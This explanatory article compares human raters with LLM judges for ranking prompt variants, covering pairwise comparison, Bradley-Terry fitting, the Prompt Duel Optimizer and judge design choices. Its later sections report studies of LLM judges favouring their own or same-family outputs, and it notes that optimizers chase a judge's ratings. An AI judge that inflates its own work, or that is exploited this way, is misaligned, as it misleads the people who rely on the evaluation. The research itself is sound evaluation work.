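# Ranking Prompts with Human Raters Instead of a Language-Model Judge: Costs, Benefits and Failure Modes

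## What it means to rank prompts, and who can do the ranking

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do. It can be one line ("Summarise this complaint in two sentences") or several pages of rules for a customer service bot. Almost any task can be worded in many ways, and teams that build on language models tend to collect several wordings, called prompt variants. Ranking them means ordering them by how well a model does the task with each one.

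When a team has no list of right answers to check against, it often uses a second language model, called an LLM judge, to score or compare the outputs each prompt produces. In human-in-the-loop ranking, people read the outputs instead, and their judgements decide the order of the prompts. The two methods differ in cost and in the kinds of errors they make, and they sometimes rank different prompts first.

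### Why the wording matters

A language model has to infer its task from the text of the prompt. Wording therefore affects which task the model does, as *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) concludes from many earlier experiments. Layout, the order of the examples and irrelevant sentences can all shift the results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning, though the models tested are now old.

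It is hard to guess whether a change to a prompt will help or hurt. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added the same generic rules to the prompts for different tasks and ran them on Qwen 2.5, a small open model. The number of fully correct outputs rose from 4 in 30 to 22 in 30 on a task that required strictly formatted data, but fell from 26 to 9 on one that required answers with citations from supplied documents.

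Some of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of scoring, and some averages out over many questions. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and traced much of the variation to rigid answer matching, which marks a right answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times with each of two prompts, "Please answer" and "I order you to answer". The success rate on single questions differed by up to about 60 percentage points, in both directions, but the difference disappeared over the whole set. A team that tries two prompts on only two or three inputs can easily mistake a difference on those inputs for a general improvement.

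In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to picking the best prompt by reading it. They generated 9,000 variants of a prompt for classifying software requirements, ran them on five open models, and tried to predict the results from measurable features of the text, such as sentence length and grammatical structure. The features explained about 40% of the variation in performance, which is enough to discard weak candidates with little effort but not to choose the best one.

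Human intuitions about good prompts are unreliable too. Telling a model to act as a world-class expert is standard advice, but Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes tests on six models in which doing so did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. A ranking therefore has to be based on the prompts' outputs. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) even hides the prompts from its LLM judge so that it assesses only the outputs.

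### From a variant to a rank

Take a shop that wants a model to answer customer emails, and three variants of the instruction:

- A: "Reply in under 80 words and say what happens next."
- B: "Write a polite reply to this email."
- C: "You are a world-class customer service expert. Reply to this email."

The inputs are five real emails. The target model, meaning the model that runs the variants, answers every email under every variant, which makes 15 outputs. A rater then looks at two replies to the same email, without seeing the prompts, and picks the better one. Three pairs of variants and five emails make 15 judgements. Suppose they come out like this:

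| Email | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | A | A | B |
| Double charge | A | A | C |
| Cracked mug | B | A | B |
| Locked account | A | C | C |
| Cancelled order | B | A | B |
| Total | A 3, B 2 | A 4, C 1 | B 3, C 2 |

Variant A won seven of its ten comparisons, B five and C three, so the aggregate rank is A, B, C. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, write the same chain in symbols. The target model's output for prompt p and input x is f_p(x), and a judgement compares f_A(x) with f_B(x). The win rate of A against B is the share of inputs on which A's output wins. Here A won on three of five inputs, so its win rate against B is 60%.

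The ranking is based on an average over these emails. Prompt C produced the best reply to the customer with the locked account, so a shop that mostly gets emails about locked accounts might rank the same three prompts in the opposite order.

### Three sources of judgement

The judgement in the middle of the chain can come from an answer key or automatic test, from an LLM judge, or from people.

A team with an answer key can run each prompt variant on the inputs the key covers and keep the variant with the best score. It can do the same with tests that a program can run, such as whether the output parses as valid data or whether a piece of code runs. Where an answer key exists, neither a person nor an LLM judge is needed to establish correctness, and counting correct answers is cheaper and more reliable than using either.

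Keys have limits. *Flaw or Artifact?* found that literal matching can reject correct answers. Commey's citation check confirms only that a citation marker is present, not whether the source supports the claim. Results also depend on what somebody decides to count as a pass. GPT-4o beat random guessing by about 22 percentage points when Meincke and colleagues required a right answer in most of 100 attempts, but by about 5 points, within the margin of error, when they required all 100 to be right.

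Many outputs can't be checked against an answer key. An email about a cracked mug, for example, has no single correct reply, so a person or a model has to judge the replies. An LLM judge works from written criteria. Human raters use criteria too, but they also apply their own sense of what makes a good reply, and in many products they resemble the people who will read the output.

Automatic prompt optimisation, in which software writes and tests the variants itself, has drawn on all of these sources. Early systems such as APE (2022) and Promptbreeder (2023) scored candidates against labelled examples. Labels are expensive, and in 2024 Lin and colleagues used people's choices between outputs instead. Wu and colleagues' Prompt Duel Optimizer also compares outputs, but it uses an LLM judge because they considered human preferences impractical at scale. PrefPO runs with or without labels, and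 on six of nine reasoning tasks it did about as well without them. The newest work applies the method to the judges. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop et al., 2026) keeps re-optimising a judge's prompt as feedback accumulates. Cheap judgements made all this practical, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the software optimises for the judge's ratings, which may not match success at the task.

### Comparing outputs and scoring them

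In a pairwise comparison, a rater judges which of two outputs for the same input is better. In pointwise scoring, the rater grades one output on its own, for example from 1 to 5. Scores need a stable scale, but one rater may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and the same rater's standards may shift over an afternoon. Comparison removes most of that problem, although scores look more informative. When Wu and colleagues had LLM judges choose among 50 prompts using both methods, pairwise comparison found the better prompt in seven of eight cases.

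A forced choice produces a winner even when the rater sees little difference between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLM judges gave paired answers almost identical scores, on average 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale. When asked to choose, the same judges still picked a winner, but on many questions their choice flipped when the question was repeated. Letting the rater declare a tie or skip the pair helps. In *LLM Prompt Evaluation for Educational Applications* (2026), Holmes, Coscia and colleagues gave a skip button to the eight people who ranked their six prompts.

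Pairwise results need a further step before they form a ranking, because some pairs may have many comparisons and others few or none. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each variant i a strength s_i and sets the chance that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal strengths give a win probability of 0.5. Only the difference between strengths affects the probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. Fitted to the table above, the model gives A a strength of 0.58, B 0 and C −0.58. The chance that A beats B is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.58)), or 64%, and the chance that A beats C is 76%. The raw win rates were 60% and 80%, and the fitted chances differ because the model places all three strengths on one scale. Five emails are far too few to trust either set of numbers.

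The model also estimates win probabilities for pairs of prompts that nobody compared directly. Holmes and colleagues report one such probability that rounds to 100%. These estimates depend entirely on the assumption that a single scale of strength fits every prompt.

### When a judge disagrees on the items and agrees on the order

Noise is random error, such as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button or a model returns a different verdict on a second run. More judgements average it out. Bias is systematic error, such as a preference for longer replies or, in LLM judges, self-preference (overrating their own outputs). More judgements from the same biased rater reduce the noise but leave the bias unchanged.

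Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, show both noise and bias. They took 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the replies of two anonymous chatbots, and had five LLM judges decide the same contests. On 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear gap in the human votes, they measured how many verdicts it took to reproduce the human winner reliably. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the pairs. Human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. GPT-6 Luna, run with reasoning turned off, failed on 16 pairs even with the largest samples, which had up to 100 verdicts. This looks like bias relative to the voters, which a larger sample would probably not remove.

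Two statistics describe agreement between a judge and people, and they measure different things. Cohen's kappa works on single items. If p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the models that came closest to the human ratings agreed with them 79% of the time, but kappa between people and models was 0.34 to 0.44. Kendall's tau compares two finished rankings. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. With three variants and one swapped pair, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

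A low kappa can go with a high tau. Suppose people prefer variant A to variant B on 80 of 100 inputs, and a judge disagrees with them on 35 of the 100, at random. The judge then picks A on 52 of the 80 inputs where people chose A and on 7 of the other 20, for a total of 59 wins. Kappa is only 0.22, but A still ranks first. If all 35 disagreements instead fall on inputs where people chose A, because the judge penalizes something about A's style, A gets 45 wins and B ranks first. Raw agreement is still 65%, and kappa rises to 0.34.

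Real judges show both patterns. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) compared 42 sets of LLM-generated labels with human labels of how well a passage answers a search query. Agreement on the labels was poor, with kappa between 0.06 and 0.29, but the resulting rankings of search systems matched the human ranking with a tau of 0.83 to 0.95. Han and Kim expected the same result, but their median tau was 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold they had set in advance. Haiku did combine a low kappa with a high tau (0.27 and 0.89), but Luna was low on both (0.05 and 0.17).

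The difference in strength between the disputed variants explains much of this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two variants of nearly equal strength should split their contests almost evenly, so a contrary verdict on such a pair does the ranking little harm. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. The rankings got sharply worse as the errors moved from close pairs to pairs that were far apart. They then tested six real models on two collections of school texts. A judge's consistency on far-apart pairs when the two texts swapped places strongly predicted the accuracy of its ranking (correlation 0.90), while its consistency on close pairs predicted little (0.25).

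A judge that reliably ranks the worst prompt last may still not help choose between the best two, because the variants that remain at the final choice tend to be close in quality.

### Preferred or correct

A ranking can show which output people prefer, or which output is correct or useful. Han and Kim stress that arena votes record preference. In their data, the larger judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, matched the voters less well than the cheaper Haiku did. This may be because larger models give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, though Han and Kim did not test that explanation. If so, the larger models are worse judges of what people prefer but might be better judges of accuracy.

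People's ratings of usefulness can also fail to measure actual usefulness. Brocai and Becker point out that teachers' opinions of a text's readability don't measure what students understand.

The choice of rater depends on the question. If the shop wants to know which reply customers like, customers' own choices are the standard, and an LLM judge can only estimate them. If it wants to know which reply is correct, it needs an answer key or a rater, human or otherwise, who has the facts. A customer who doesn't know the refund policy may well choose the warmest of three replies without noticing that it promises a refund the shop does not owe.

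## Running the ranking with a language model as judge

One person can compare three prompt variants, which make three pairs, in an afternoon. Fifty variants make 1,225 pairs, and each pair must be judged on many inputs. An LLM judge can make far more of these comparisons than people can, but it still helps to choose them carefully.

The method became popular in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, recount that GPT-4 agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other on writing and role-play, but did worse on mathematics and reasoning. Few later studies compare their judge with people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies with an LLM judge had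 validated it against human judgement.

### How the Prompt Duel Optimizer works

Wu and colleagues treat the choice of a prompt as a "dueling bandit" problem, in which the only way to learn about the options is to compare two at a time, and each comparison uses up a resource, here a call to the judge. The Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) is designed to use those calls on pairs whose result is still in doubt.

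Suppose the shop with the three email prompts has run six rounds of ten comparisons each. The wins below are made up.

| Pair | Wins so far | Share for the first prompt | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12–8 | 60% | 34% to 86% |
| A against C | 16–4 | 80% | 54% to 100% |
| B against C | 11–9 | 55% | 29% to 81% |

The range is the share plus or minus √(α ln t / N), where N is the number of comparisons for that pair (20), t is the number of the next round (7), and α sets how cautious the search is (0.7 here). With these values, the margin is 26 percentage points.

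PDO first picks one prompt for the next duel. It counts how many opponents each prompt could still plausibly beat, meaning that the top of its range reaches 50%. A and B could each beat both opponents, but C could beat only B, because its range against A stops at 46%. PDO therefore rules out C for this pick. To decide between A and B, it draws a random win probability for each contest from a distribution based on the wins so far. For A against B, this is a Beta(13, 9) distribution, which centres on 59%. Say the draws give A 57% against B and 78% against C, while B gets 43% against A and 52% against C. A beats two opponents and B beats one, so PDO picks A. Another draw might have favoured B, and this randomness means that a promising prompt can still be picked after a few unlucky verdicts.

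Next, PDO picks A's opponent from the prompts that A has not clearly beaten. A's range against C starts at 54%, above 50%, so C is excluded for now. A's range against B starts at 34%, below 50%, so B is the opponent. If several prompts qualified, PDO would use a second random draw to pick the one with the highest sampled chance of beating A. The technique is called Double Thompson Sampling because it uses two draws.

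The judge then compares A's and B's replies to ten more emails. If B wins six of them, the table entry for A against B becomes 16–14 and the next round begins. At the end, PDO ranks prompts by Copeland score, the number of opponents a prompt beats more than half the time. A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, so A wins.

The Copeland score ignores margins, so A's 16–14 win over B counts as much as its 16–4 win over C. But it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption that every prompt can be placed on a single scale of strength. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, all three would score 1, and the tie would show that there is no clear winner.

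Every few rounds, PDO also has a language model rewrite the leading prompt and adds the rewrite to the pool with no record of past comparisons. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues started with 20 prompts and, at rounds 10 and 20, replaced the ten weakest with rewrites of the leader. Compared with a fixed pool, this brought a statistically significant gain on eight of 16 tasks and made none worse.

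### What the optimizer achieved

The 16 multiple-choice tasks came from BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the prompts and judged the outputs. The main competing method was Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization (SPO), from 2025, which also needs no labels. SPO writes a new prompt and has a judge compare its outputs with those of the current best prompt. It discards the loser immediately, so one wrong verdict can eliminate the better prompt.

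PDO had the highest accuracy of any method without labels on 13 of the 16 tasks. On Tracking-7, where the model must follow seven objects through a series of swaps, its prompt scored 64%, compared with 54% for the next best method. On Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, the scores were 94% and 86%.

PDO's 13 wins make its advantage look more uniform than it was. On two of those tasks, formal fallacies and questions about a table of penguins, it led by half a percentage point or less, far smaller than the variation between runs. On a logic puzzle with seven objects, PDO's prompt scored 71%, compared with 74% for no special prompt.

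Choosing the pairs carefully saved judge calls. Wu and colleagues also ran PDO on four kinds of question from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, starting from 50 prompts. On three of the four, the prompt PDO ranked first after five rounds was about as good as the one ranked first after 15 rounds of randomly chosen pairs. The differences were small, around a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The final scores also came from an LLM judge, although judges from other model families scored PDO's prompts above SPO's as well.

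### The judge's skill depends on the task

PDO's weak spot among the 16 tasks was Geometric, where the model has to name a shape from its drawing commands. SPO scored 65% on it and PDO 60%. When Wu and colleagues used labels to pick the best of PDO's candidates, accuracy on this task was 11 points higher, so the search had found better prompts that the judge did not pick.

They then measured how often the judge chose the correct answer when two prompts led to different ones. A coin toss would score 50%.

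| Judge | Geometric | Tracking-7 | Web of Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87% | 98% | 99% |

A judge that is right 59% of the time is still better than chance, so in principle more comparisons should help, but it takes a great many more. Suppose two prompts give different answers on 30 inputs, and A is right on 20 of them and B on ten. A perfect judge gives A 67% of the wins, a judge with 89% accuracy gives it 63%, and a judge with 59% accuracy gives it 53%. Distinguishing a 53% share from an even split takes about 20 times as many comparisons as distinguishing a 63% share from an even split.

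More rounds can make up for a judge's errors when those errors are random. Wu and colleagues ran PDO on 20 prompts whose accuracy they knew. With a judge that always chose the more accurate prompt, the best one was in the lead by round four. With Llama as judge, the leading prompt on Tracking-7 was eventually the second most accurate of the 20. On Geometric, more rounds didn't help, and the leading prompt stayed between sixth and eighth in accuracy.

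With Claude as the judge, PDO's prompts for Geometric overtook SPO's. Wu and colleagues suggest using a strong, expensive judge for the search, then running the winning prompt on a cheaper model. Both judges in their test are old now, and current models would probably do better on such puzzles. A team still has to test the judge on the task it will be used for, because a good result on Web of Lies would not have revealed the problem on Geometric.

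### Choices in setting up the judge

Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran the broadest recent test of judge set-ups, combining ten models with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. The judges rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, and their ratings were compared with human ratings. In a second task, the judges were given the correct answers to very hard exam questions and marked 600 responses as right or wrong.

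**The choice of model** mattered most in both tasks. On average, the judges' ratings were off by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, and 96.5% of their marks were correct. The second figure is probably too high, because for 553 of the 600 answers, the mark counted as correct was the one that at least 90% of the judge set-ups gave. The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Switching models changed leniency, the share of a judge's errors that let a wrong answer pass, by up to 56 percentage points. A team that changes its judge model halfway through a project can't safely compare the old scores with the new ones.

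**Reference answers.** A judge that is given the right answer only has to compare two texts, whereas Llama had to solve the Geometric problems itself. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that reference answers reduce a judge's failures on mathematics and reasoning. The shop doesn't have a reference answer for each email, but it can give the judge its refund policy.

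A more detailed rubric with examples cut the average deviation on toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points but made almost no difference on sentiment, where people agree more about what the word means. On the exam answers, detailed instructions made judges much stricter without changing their accuracy much. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. A rubric helped most models. Adding examples of past preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5, and the models' written justifications often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

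Changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points out of seven. Judges overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because zero looks like "neutral" rather than the middle of the range. Finer scales, such as 0 to 100, gave somewhat smaller errors. Scoring every variant on the same scale cancels much of this kind of shift out of the ranking.

Pairwise comparison avoids the problem, but it doesn't always beat pointwise scoring as clearly as it did for Wu and colleagues. On the research proposals, the best model was right 60% of the time when it compared two proposals and 58% of the time when it scored each one alone.

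LLM judges often have a position bias, meaning they tend to prefer an output because of where it appears. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability that a model gave to one of them moved by up to 25 percentage points. One common remedy, used by PDO, is to shuffle the order at random, which needs no extra calls and turns the bias into noise. Another is to run every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls but cancels the bias within each pair and shows how large it is.

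The size of the order effect is worth knowing because models that were more sensitive to order in the *TASTE* experiment also tended to be less accurate, even after averaging over both orders. Brocai and Becker's results on clearly unequal school texts were consistent with this. A judge whose verdict on an obviously unequal pair changes with the order needs replacing, because averaging will only hide the problem.

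The evidence on ties and repeated judgments is thinner. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that forced choices between near-equal answers were unstable, which is a reason to allow ties. A sensible default is to count a verdict as a tie if it flips when the outputs swap places. Repeating the same question helps with close pairs. If the judge nearly always returns the same verdict, a second call adds almost nothing, and the money is better spent on a new input.

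The judge can also reason for longer before each verdict. This made no difference to accuracy on the exam answers. On the research proposals, it raised Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved consistently.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be useless for ranking, for example if it gives every output 80 out of 100. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows a milder version of this problem in two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97% of the responses, and Qwen did so for 92%.

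Nine people scored the same responses. The correlation between the judges' scores and the average human score was 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. The human raters agreed with each other almost perfectly (average correlation 0.97), so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlations. However, such close agreement is rare for open-ended text, and the responses came from a tiny version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Current judges would probably match people better.

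Even with a strong judge, repeated calls reveal noise but not bias. If a biased judge gives stable verdicts, a team may become more confident in the wrong prompt. To find out whether the verdicts are valid, the team has to compare them with something outside the judge, such as an answer key or human ratings.

### Expert and open-ended judgement

When a question can't have an answer key, expert opinion is often the only standard, and experts disagree. *TASTE* shows how hard it is to test a judge in that situation. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

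At first the researchers agreed with colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Some of the disagreement came from carelessness, such as misreading a proposal. More came from different expectations about whether a technique would work or different views of what makes research valuable. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree on these 77% of the time.

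Models did much worse on these relatively clear cases. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, in which both proposals answered the same question. Ranking prompts always involves comparing answers to the same question. The models seem to have given too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions in the rubric not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from view, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points. Eighteen pairs are very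 few, but the same failure could plausibly occur elsewhere. For example, a judge of customer emails might prefer the reply that repeats the customer's complaint most faithfully over the one that solves the problem.

The benchmark is also small. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and ten researchers can't represent a whole field. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark as a measure of research judgement, but it matters less for testing whether a model can replace a quick expert review, because the researchers gave quick reviews.

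Models do far better at research when they can see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems and learn from each outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score using less than half as much computing power. It could correct a bad guess after the next experiment, whereas a judge of proposals or email replies gets no such feedback.

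### Where a model judge works well

An LLM judge is most useful when the criteria are explicit and there is a lot to read. In the toxicity test, the judges' average ratings were within 0.16 points of the human averages on the seven-point scale, while two widely used toxicity classifiers were off by 0.8 and 1.0 points. A judge also applies the same instructions to every output, without drifting as human raters do.

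An LLM judge is faster than human raters, so a team can test its prompts more often. PDO took a few minutes to run ten rounds on each kind of MS MARCO question. Commey estimates that judging a thousand outputs takes an LLM hours and people days, and that the LLM costs a small fraction as much. Commey recommends a fixed set of 50 to 200 test cases, small enough to run after every change to a prompt. With an LLM judge, the shop could add a sentence about refunds and find out the same morning whether it had made the replies about late parcels worse.

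## Circularity when models score models

An LLM judge was trained on much of the same text as the target model, and may even be the same model. Using its verdicts as evidence is therefore partly circular, which can lead a team to a false conclusion in three ways.

A judge may score its own outputs, or those of a model from the same family. If it overrates them, the team will overestimate how well the model that produced them, or a prompt running on it, does the task.

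A team may use one model both to choose a prompt and to grade the result. The winning prompt was selected for qualities that the model scores highly, so the same model will give it a good grade even if the prompt does the task no better. The team then concludes that the prompt is an improvement.

Different judges may also make the same errors, so a team may believe a second judge has confirmed a result when both judges are wrong.

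### Measuring self-preference

A judge that ranks its own answers first might be right, so a measurement of self-preference needs some independent standard of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which asked for answers to questions or summaries of news articles. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 outputs on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models scored them too. A regression then split each judge's score into parts:

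judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the output) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

The constant reflects how lenient or strict the judge is. The judge's preference for its own outputs is γ, and its preference for outputs from other models in its family is λ. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the constant is zero. If people rate two outputs at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gives 0.40 to an unrelated model's output and 0.65 to its own.

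The real effects were much smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs by about 0.02 on that scale. This was still enough to matter, because the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own outputs, mainly because it scored their faithfulness to the source too harshly. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

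The regression can't show why a judge favours its own outputs. If a judge scores bulleted lists higher than people do, and also writes more of them, the result looks the same as if it favoured outputs because it wrote them. The difference hardly matters to someone who only needs a ranking, since the wrong output wins in both cases.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, on 620 medical questions that US physicians had asked in their daily work. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers with the names hidden and the order shuffled. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues subtracted the place given by the model that wrote it from the average place given by the other seven. Both places are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

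All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, but the size of the gap varied widely. The average places below are calculated from the published win rates and differences.

| Judge | Place given by the other judges | Place given by itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
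| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Opus's figure is moderate but close to the highest it could have been, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average and Opus ranked them first almost every time.

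As a judge, Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of their competitors. It seems to score all answers strictly, and other models' answers more strictly than its own. A team that looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that Terra underrates its own answers relative to others.

Hiding the authors' names does very little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the judges must be reacting to something in the text. Removing the scoring criteria made no real difference either (1.26 places on 100 questions). In 200 simulated consultations with patients, self-preference was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. The study covers 13,760 judgements in total.

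The same-family figure was 1.27 places, but it includes each model's verdicts on its own answers, so it isn't separate evidence of family preference. A larger limitation is that physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the standard of quality is the judgment of seven other models. If Sol correctly rates its own answers higher than the other models do, the method counts the difference as bias.

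### Quality and confusion can look like bias

Some reported self-preference comes from making the wrong comparison. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of older open models. No model judged its own text, so any favouritism was towards other models in its family. The Qwen judge appeared biased because it gave Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more support than other families' answers, while the Yi judge appeared fair because it gave Yi's answers no extra support.

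But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst, so Awuni and colleagues compared the judges on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both gaps were 7.6 points. All four families got more support from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The gap persisted when they controlled for quality using human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons.

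Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a more serious objection. A model that got a question wrong often can't tell which of two answers to it is right, so it may pick its own wrong answer but would have picked another model's just as readily. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose it.

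On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning on average, compared with 34% for other models' wrong answers, so only 20 percentage points were self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33% chance and other models' wrong answers a slightly higher one. Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced the methods of four earlier studies, controlling for how judges score other models' wrong answers removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half the results were no longer statistically significant.

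The 90% can still do harm, because the judge chose the wrong answer whatever the reason. Confusion should at least spread the errors more evenly across the competing prompts, so more comparisons help. The remaining 10% is concentrated in certain places, including the larger Qwen models and open-ended tasks such as following instructions. On those tasks, the standard of quality was itself a set of LLM verdicts. All the models tested are now old.

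The objection also explains only part of the medical results. A confused judge ranks answers partly at random, which pulls their average rank towards the middle of the list, 4.5. This could explain why the two Qwen judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, since the others placed those answers near the bottom. But the other judges gave Terra's answers an average rank of 3.7, so confusion should have moved them down towards 4.5, and Terra instead ranked them at 1.4.

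### When every prompt runs on the same model

Most of this research compares models. A team ranking prompts often runs all of them on one target model, and this changes the effect of the bias. Write the judge's score for variant v as

score_v = q_v + b + c_v

where q_v is the quality of the outputs, b is a bonus for text from the judge's own family, and c_v is a further bonus for the style that this particular prompt draws out. The difference between two variants is then

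score_A − score_B = (q_A − q_B) + (c_A − c_B)

The family bonus b has dropped out. It inflates every score but can't change the order. The style bonus stays.

In the shop's case, suppose the true quality of the three email prompts is 4.0, 3.8 and 3.5. The numbers are invented.

| Variant | True quality | Same model, equal bonus of 0.3 | Same model, bonus depends on style | Only B runs on the judge's family |
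|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: under 80 words | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| B: polite reply | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| C: world-class expert | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

If all three prompts get the same bonus, A stays first. In the next column, the bonus is 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C, and B comes first. This could happen because B lets the model write as it normally does, while A's word limit makes it write in a terser style that is less familiar to a related judge.

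There is decent evidence that familiarity partly explains why judges favor text from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, using the probability the judge assigned to each successive word or word fragment. Text from the judge's own family was about twice as predictable per fragment. When they controlled for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%. This is a correlation, and something else could make a text both more predictable and better liked.

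Experiments that change the style of the answers come closer to showing what causes self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured self-preference as the gap between a judge's win rate for its own answers and the win rate three other models gave those answers. They then had another model rewrite both competing answers in the same catchy style. This cut the gap by more than half, from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for a larger model in the same family.

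Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it came back when they removed the stylistic differences more completely. They suggest that judges can recognise their own work on several levels, including its meaning. If so, a prompt could gain an advantage by drawing out the content, as well as the phrasing, that a judge would have chosen.

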